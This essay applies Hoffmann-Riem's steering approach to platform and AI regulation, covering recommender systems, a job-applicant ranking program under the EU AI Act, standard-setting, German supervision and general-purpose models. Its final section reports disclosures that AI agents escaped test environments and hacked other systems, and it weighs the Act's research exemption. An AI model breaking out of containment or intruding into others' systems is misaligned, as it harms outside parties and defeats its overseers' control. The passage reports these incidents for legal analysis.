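Hoffmann-Riem argues for more state involvement because of how platform markets work. In an ordinary market, prices let customers compare offers and leave a company that charges too much. Platform users provide their attention and data instead, and they cannot tell what either is worth to the company. Germany amended its civil code in 2021 to treat personal data much like payment for a digital service, which gives users consumer rights and more information. Hoffmann-Riem notes that the reform does not help them work out the value of what they hand over.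 He concludes from this, and from the advantages of size, that market forces largely fail to limit the platforms' power and that this can justify state intervention. His argument is strongest against leaving companies to arrange their own affairs, but it does not show which of the other arrangements would work.

### A recommender system at three levels

Suppose a video platform's software chooses which clips to show each user. The list of clips is the output. The impact includes the list's effects on the user, such as keeping her watching or changing her mind, and on third parties, such as a news channel that loses viewers because it is ranked lower. Hoffmann-Riem mentions possible outcomes of social media such as changes in how public opinion forms, the range of views people encounter and how democracy works.

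At the level of output, a legislature can regulate how the platform makes the list, for example by forbidding the use of certain data or requiring the platform to explain its ranking. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022 after Hoffmann-Riem had finished his book, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems. An official can check fairly easily that the statement exists, but she can't tell from this whether users watch anything different.

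Rules aimed at impact try to change what happens to the user. Under the same act, very large platforms must offer at least one version of the recommender that does not rely on profiling her. Hoffmann-Riem suggests that legislatures might ban microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to narrow groups, for certain purposes. These rules can also fail in the ways Mayntz described. If the version without profiling is tedious, hardly anyone will choose it, and the platform will have obeyed the law without changing what people watch.

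For outcomes, the act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate and elections. Merger control could also help, since one company's ranking matters less when people get their news from several. Hoffmann-Riem thinks it has so far done too little to stop platforms buying promising start-ups. He also considers measures outside regulation. For example, when digital teaching widens the gap between pupils, a school can lend laptops to those who have none.

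A platform can show different rankings to two randomly chosen groups and compare what they watch. This gives a far better estimate of impact than an inspector can get by measuring dust from a furnace before and after a permit. The experiment is much less useful for estimating outcomes, because people in the two groups talk to each other, vote in the same elections and follow the same public debate. The platform also holds the results, so a legal right of access for outside researchers would itself be a means of steering through information.

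Good results for individuals can also add up to a bad result for society. Each user may prefer a ranking that matches her opinions, even if everyone encounters fewer views as a result. Hoffmann-Riem makes a similar point about online shops that set a separate price for each customer. Each price at first affects only the customer who is charged it, but the practice also changes how prices work in the market. He therefore suggests that when a technology brings social change, lawmakers should give more attention than usual to the connections between the levels.

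### What his colleagues added in 2020

In March 2020 Hoffmann-Riem's former students held a workshop in Hamburg for his eightieth birthday. Eifert (2020) published the papers as *Digitale Disruption und Recht* (digital disruption and law). In his preface he observes that legal systems tend to develop gradually rather than start afresh, so sudden technological breaks are especially hard for them to handle.

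Thomas Wischmeyer's paper concerned AI and a new "architecture" of giving reasons. The duty to give reasons belongs to the juristic method, since a citizen can hardly challenge a decision, or a court review it, without knowing the grounds. Hoffmann-Riem also treats it as a means of steering, because an official who will have to justify her decision may decide differently. Wischmeyer (2018) started from existing law and argued that the question is how it already regulates AI, from the constitution to product liability, and whether it needs adapting. Ordinary legal interpretation can establish which rules apply. The steering approach helps to determine whether they need adapting, because that depends on their effects.

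Another speaker, Thomas Vesting, gave a reason to doubt that programmers could supply the missing explanations. He reported, based on the literary scholar Hans Ulrich Gumbrecht's conversations with software designers in Silicon Valley, that programmers cannot present their solutions as planned, even in retrospect. Vesting also departed from the reformers' habit of learning from particular fields of law. He thought that experience from individual fields could show how digital technology changes law only if one already had a theory of what to look for.

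Timo Rademacher spoke about AI and a new "architecture" of responsibility. When a court decides who must pay for damage, it allocates responsibility by the juristic method. A legislature can also use liability to steer, by placing it on the party best able to investigate a risk, which gives that party a motive to investigate. Hoffmann-Riem and Fritzsche had discussed in 2009 how liability could stimulate the production of knowledge. Placing liability on the party best able to investigate is also one answer to whom to sue when many actors have built a system together. It works only if somebody can trace the damage to the liable party, which is difficult when the system is opaque.

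Christian Djeffal relied most openly on steering ideas. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance* (Djeffal 2020), in the volume by Wischmeyer and Rademacher, he asked what guides the use of AI in German government and listed law, technology, organisation, strategies and visions. In his account, law can motivate the use of AI as well as limit it and influence its design. For example, to protect privacy, the law normally requires Germany's federal office for information security to search government data traffic automatically, and lets its staff look at the data once the software has flagged an anomaly.

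Djeffal's main example of a limit is section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act. It lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, meaning a specialist body's freedom to judge whether legal conditions are met. This follows Hoffmann-Riem's distinction between rules that people must interpret and rules that software can execute. But traffic control systems on German roads already impose binding speed limits under a provision that grants discretion. Lawyers justify this by treating the provision as a special rule that overrides section 35a. Djeffal finds this solution pragmatic but insufficient because it gives no guidance on protecting people's rights when a machine exercises discretion.

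His most telling example is from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to compare tax-relevant data and notify people of apparent debts. The algorithm produced many clearly false decisions and up to fifty times as many proceedings as before. The authority could not answer all the enquiries, so it hired temporary workers and passed calls to a private call centre. People who were least able to defend themselves suffered most. The failure was visible in the effect on recipients and the shortage of staff to help them, but anyone who looked only at the number of notices would have thought the authority was efficient.

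Djeffal concludes that compliance has to begin during a system's design, because later oversight can find and solve only some problems. His list of guidelines helps officials see where they might intervene. But he offers little evidence that strategies or visions change how engineers build AI, and he concedes that nobody can accurately assess how guidelines affect a technology that is still emerging.

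## What does the approach show about the EU's AI Act?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a few months before Hoffmann-Riem finished his book. In the foreword he writes that the proposals then before the EU legislature were, in his opinion, still not sufficient. His chapter on the draft is more reserved. He summarises the provisions, says a full critique would take too much room, and mostly reports other lawyers' criticisms. Veale and Borgesius complained of vague terms and weak remedies for users. They also objected that the draft stopped member states from passing stricter rules, and concluded that it would do more to deregulate AI than to restrain it. Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann criticised the draft for letting companies certify their own systems without an outside check. They also noted that it gave no rights to people judged by AI and did not count emotion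 recognition by private companies as high-risk.

The draft borrowed from product law, which lawmakers had designed for physical goods, and Hoffmann-Riem was not sure that it would fit software. He also noted that the draft had no special rules for AI research, even though research might lead to unforeseen and irreversible developments. He warned that AI was moving so fast that the draft might soon be inadequate.

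That warning came true within about a year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. Dominik Klaus, who wrote his doctoral thesis during the negotiations, remarks in *Digitales Risiko* (digital risk, Klaus 2025) that an Act without rules for general-purpose AI would have been out of date when it entered into force in 2024. The legislators added a chapter on such models in the final round of talks.

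The final Act also met several of the other criticisms. People affected by a high-risk system can complain to an authority, and for most listed uses they can demand an explanation of the decision. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats most other uses of it as high-risk. Member states may keep or pass laws that protect workers better. But companies still certify most high-risk systems themselves, and the Act now expressly exempts research, which the draft did not mention.

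### A program that ranks job applicants

For example, a software company might sell a program for ranking job applicants, and an engineering firm might use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The Act governs this program through regulated self-regulation. The table shows how the Act, as amended in July 2026, applies to the program. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the text with the changes marked, as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke 2026).

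| Step | Who decides | What the state can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class (Article 6, Annex III) | The software company, using a list in the Act that names recruitment | An authority can correct the classification, and fine a company that chose the wrong one to escape its duties |
| Risk management (Article 9) | The company identifies the risks and judges which remaining ones are acceptable | A documented process that the company keeps up to date; the authority can dispute its judgement |
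| Quality management (Article 17) | The company assigns responsibilities and writes its own procedures | Written procedures covering the points listed in the Act |
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No duty to follow them; the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The company checks itself and signs a declaration | No approval before sale; the authority can demand the documents afterwards |
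| Monitoring after sale (Articles 72 and 73) | The company collects and analyses data on how the program performs | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
| Market surveillance (Articles 74 and 79) | The national authority | Access, tests, corrections, withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

These duties do not yet bind the company. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier. According to the overview *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The duties for the ranking program are now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

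The company has little choice about its program's risk class. The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never one that profiles people. A program that scores applicants on their personal data profiles them.

The company has far more freedom in risk management. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them and test the result. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". Suppose the tests show that the program shortlists 30 of every 100 men but only 21 of every 100 women with similar qualifications. The Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, so the company is the first to decide. The engineering firm remains bound by the law against discrimination, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect discrimination before she could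 use that law.

The company carries out the conformity assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that it developed the program as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The program may already be on sale before anyone outside the company looks at it.

In the steering approach's terms, the ranking is the output, the impact is who gets an interview, and the outcome is who works in engineering ten years later. Most of the company's duties concern how it produces the ranking. Monitoring is supposed to cover the impact, but the data are incomplete because the engineering firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job. The records can therefore look excellent even if the program screens out the best candidates.

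An authority could find out more by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. This would measure how the program treats two equal candidates, which the company's files can't show on their own. Germany's implementing law makes such tests fairly practical by letting authorities carry out certain inspections and sample tests remotely, through programming interfaces.

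### Organisation in place of limits

Klaus finds a similar pattern in the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. All three do without prior approval by an authority and make classification central. They prescribe how companies must organise themselves instead of setting substantive limits on what companies may do. He also identifies elements of regulated self-regulation in them.

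He judges the Act against the EU's regulation on medical devices, which requires an independent body to assess all but the simplest devices before they go on sale. A company that sells a digital thermometer may therefore face an outside check that the company with the ranking program avoids.

The Act contains some outright bans, and the 2026 amendment added two, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and on those that produce depictions of child sexual abuse. But even these bans depend partly on how the provider is organised. According to the recitals of the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union 2026), they apply to systems intended to produce such material, and also to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it where the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. In the second case an authority must examine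 the provider's filters, its training of the model to refuse, and its handling of reports, much as it would examine a risk management system.

Klaus criticises "risk" as a legal concept with unclear boundaries that levels out differences. He sees contradictions in how the three laws handle high risks, given the state's duty to protect people, and finds that the laws lack systematic coherence. He also argues that delegating decisions creates problems for democracy and for the state's protection of fundamental rights, and he connects this criticism with the German constitutional principle that parliament must decide essential matters itself (Wesentlichkeitsgrundsatz).

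He proposes harmonising the laws to make them more coherent and transparent, and giving the European institutions, the public and civil society a larger part in working out their details. Harmonisation would help the software company, which may have to assess the same program twice, under data protection law and under the AI Act. It would not settle how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, but wider participation could at least put that question to people who could lose out from the answer.

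Not all these authors use the steering approach. Hoffmann-Riem uses it openly, but Klaus is a borderline case. He studies risk-based regulation as a technique and ends by considering its prospects of success, as a steering scholar would. But his main criticisms concern coherence, duties of protection and democratic legitimacy, and a lawyer trained only in the juristic method could make them too. The same is true of the early critics of the draft. Veale and Borgesius predicted an effect when they wrote of deregulation, but objecting to vague terms and missing remedies does not require a theory of steering.

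### Who should write the standards?

A harmonised standard could specify how the software company should test for bias and what results to aim for. Following it is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees must explain why the standard or the company's use of it falls short. Most companies will presumably prefer this to having to invent and defend their own method.

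The main standards bodies under the Act are CEN and CENELEC, private associations made up of national bodies such as Germany's DIN. Experts from companies do much of the work, since their employers can afford to pay for their time. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but they have fewer people to send. This imbalance matters more for AI than for many other products. Deciding how strong a bicycle helmet must be involves a value judgement about a familiar danger, while a committee that decides how unequally a program may treat men and women is working out the meaning of a fundamental right. Critics of the steering approach have objected that officials might replace the statute's idea of a good result with their own, and private experts who write AI standards could do the same.

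Public bodies have some control over the standards. The Commission requests the standard, assesses it and decides whether to publish its reference in the Official Journal. Without publication, the standard gives no presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can object. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. In 2024 it sided with two organisations that had asked for free access to standards on toy safety. These safeguards mostly allow public bodies to reject a finished text, after the committee has already made the important choices.

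Defenders of private standards reply that the state lacks the technical knowledge to write standards itself. A ministry would struggle to specify how to test a model that its manufacturer updates every few weeks, and rules that engineers find unworkable would not protect people.

Engineers know better than members of parliament how to measure the gap between 30 and 21 invitations, but their training doesn't tell them whether society should accept it. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is seven tenths of the men's, so the program would fail this test. The figure is debatable, but public authorities set it without knowing anything about machine learning. The EU could likewise set the limits itself and leave the methods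 of measurement to the standards bodies.

Relying on private knowledge also gives the standards bodies influence over the timetable. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union records that late standards, together with the late creation of national authorities and assessment structures, made compliance more expensive than expected. The legislature responded by postponing the duties. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards do not appear, but the Commission needs expertise to do so. A state that wants to use this power has to hire people who understand the technology in advance, before it knows whether a standard will be late.

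### Supervision in Germany

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany was almost a year late. The Bundestag adopted the implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt 2026), on 11 June 2026, and it took effect the day after its publication on 28 July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

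The German law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the supervisor unless it names another authority. Existing product authorities supervise AI in the products they already deal with, and the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI directly connected with regulated financial business. A chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur covers high-risk uses in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes. The agency's president and vice-presidents sit on it, take no instructions, and report to the Bundestag every year. Authorities under the law of the Länder, Germany's federal states, supervise AI used by the Länder's own public bodies and by most media companies.

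Which authority supervises the ranking program therefore depends on who uses it. If the engineering firm uses it, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible. If a city uses the same program to hire engineers, an authority of the Land is responsible. The firm risks a fine of up to €50,000 if it fails to give a rejected applicant the explanation that the Act entitles her to, but the city does not, because the law rules out fines against public bodies.

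Supervision of the tax administration is even weaker. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it uses its enforcement powers against a federal tax authority. If they do not agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case. Because the ministry has an interest in its own administration's software, this arrangement weakens the supervisor's powers more than a lawyer would see from reading those powers alone.

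The law creates a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre lends expertise to other authorities, works toward uniform answers to shared legal questions, and must involve civil society, trade unions, business and researchers. The agency also runs a central complaints office, so the applicant doesn't have to work out which authority is responsible. It is also to contribute expertise to technical standards bodies, which partly answers the objection that the state lacks knowledge, though its experts will be few among many participants.

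How well this works will depend on staffing. In its draft of March 2026, the federal government (Bundesregierung 2026) calculated that the Bundesnetzagentur needed 33.2 posts for its specialist tasks and 9.8 for general administration. It put the yearly cost to all public authorities at about €49 million, two thirds of it for the Länder and municipalities. These were plans for supervising a very large market. Staffing matters especially for one provision of the final law, which lets a company test a high-risk system in real conditions if the authority has not answered its application within 30 days. The rule encourages innovation, but it also means that a test could go ahead because the authority lacked the staff to answer in time.

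The law also requires the federal government to carry out an evaluation. According to the draft, the results may make it necessary to adjust the number of posts. The draft's term for such an adjustment is *Nachsteuerung*, literally "steering afterwards". German officials use the word for almost any later correction, so its use here does not show that the ministry has adopted Hoffmann-Riem's approach. An evaluation that counted complaints, inspections and fines would measure only output. To measure impact, the government would need to find out whether programs such as the one in the example treat applicants more fairly than before. For that comparison, it should collect data before the duties begin in December 2027.

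### General-purpose models

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT has many possible uses, so the Act regulates the model itself rather than a listed use. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", test the models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

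A code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote it, and companies, researchers and civil society took part in the process, which the Commission's AI Office organised. The Commission published the code in July 2025. A company can sign the code and use it to show that it complies, or decline to sign and show compliance in another way. The code therefore works much like a harmonised standard, although the Commission had a larger part in organising the work. The company still makes the first judgement about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

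The AI Act's enforcement powers are stronger than those for the ranking program, at least on paper. The Next Web's August 2026 article "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." reported that the Commission had gained these powers on 2 August. A single European authority now deals with a small number of very large companies, which avoids the German problem of divided supervision.

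The first serious test concerns the gap that Hoffmann-Riem noticed in 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports". On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

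Some lawyers argue that such testing falls outside the Act, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market. The exclusion is meant to leave room for innovation, and a company that had to satisfy a regulator before every experiment would probably run fewer safety tests. But under the same provision, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent which breaks into somebody else's computer is no longer being tested in a laboratory. The companies could answer that nobody planned a real-world test, and that the Act's definition of one doesn't fit an accident.

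The exemption's wording allows both readings. Given its purpose, the Commission has the better argument where outsiders are harmed, because lawmakers can exempt research on the assumption that its dangers stay inside the laboratory, and in this case they reached people outside it. If the companies win, the Act will regulate the sale of a model more strictly than the experiments that precede it, even when it is the experiments that harm other people.
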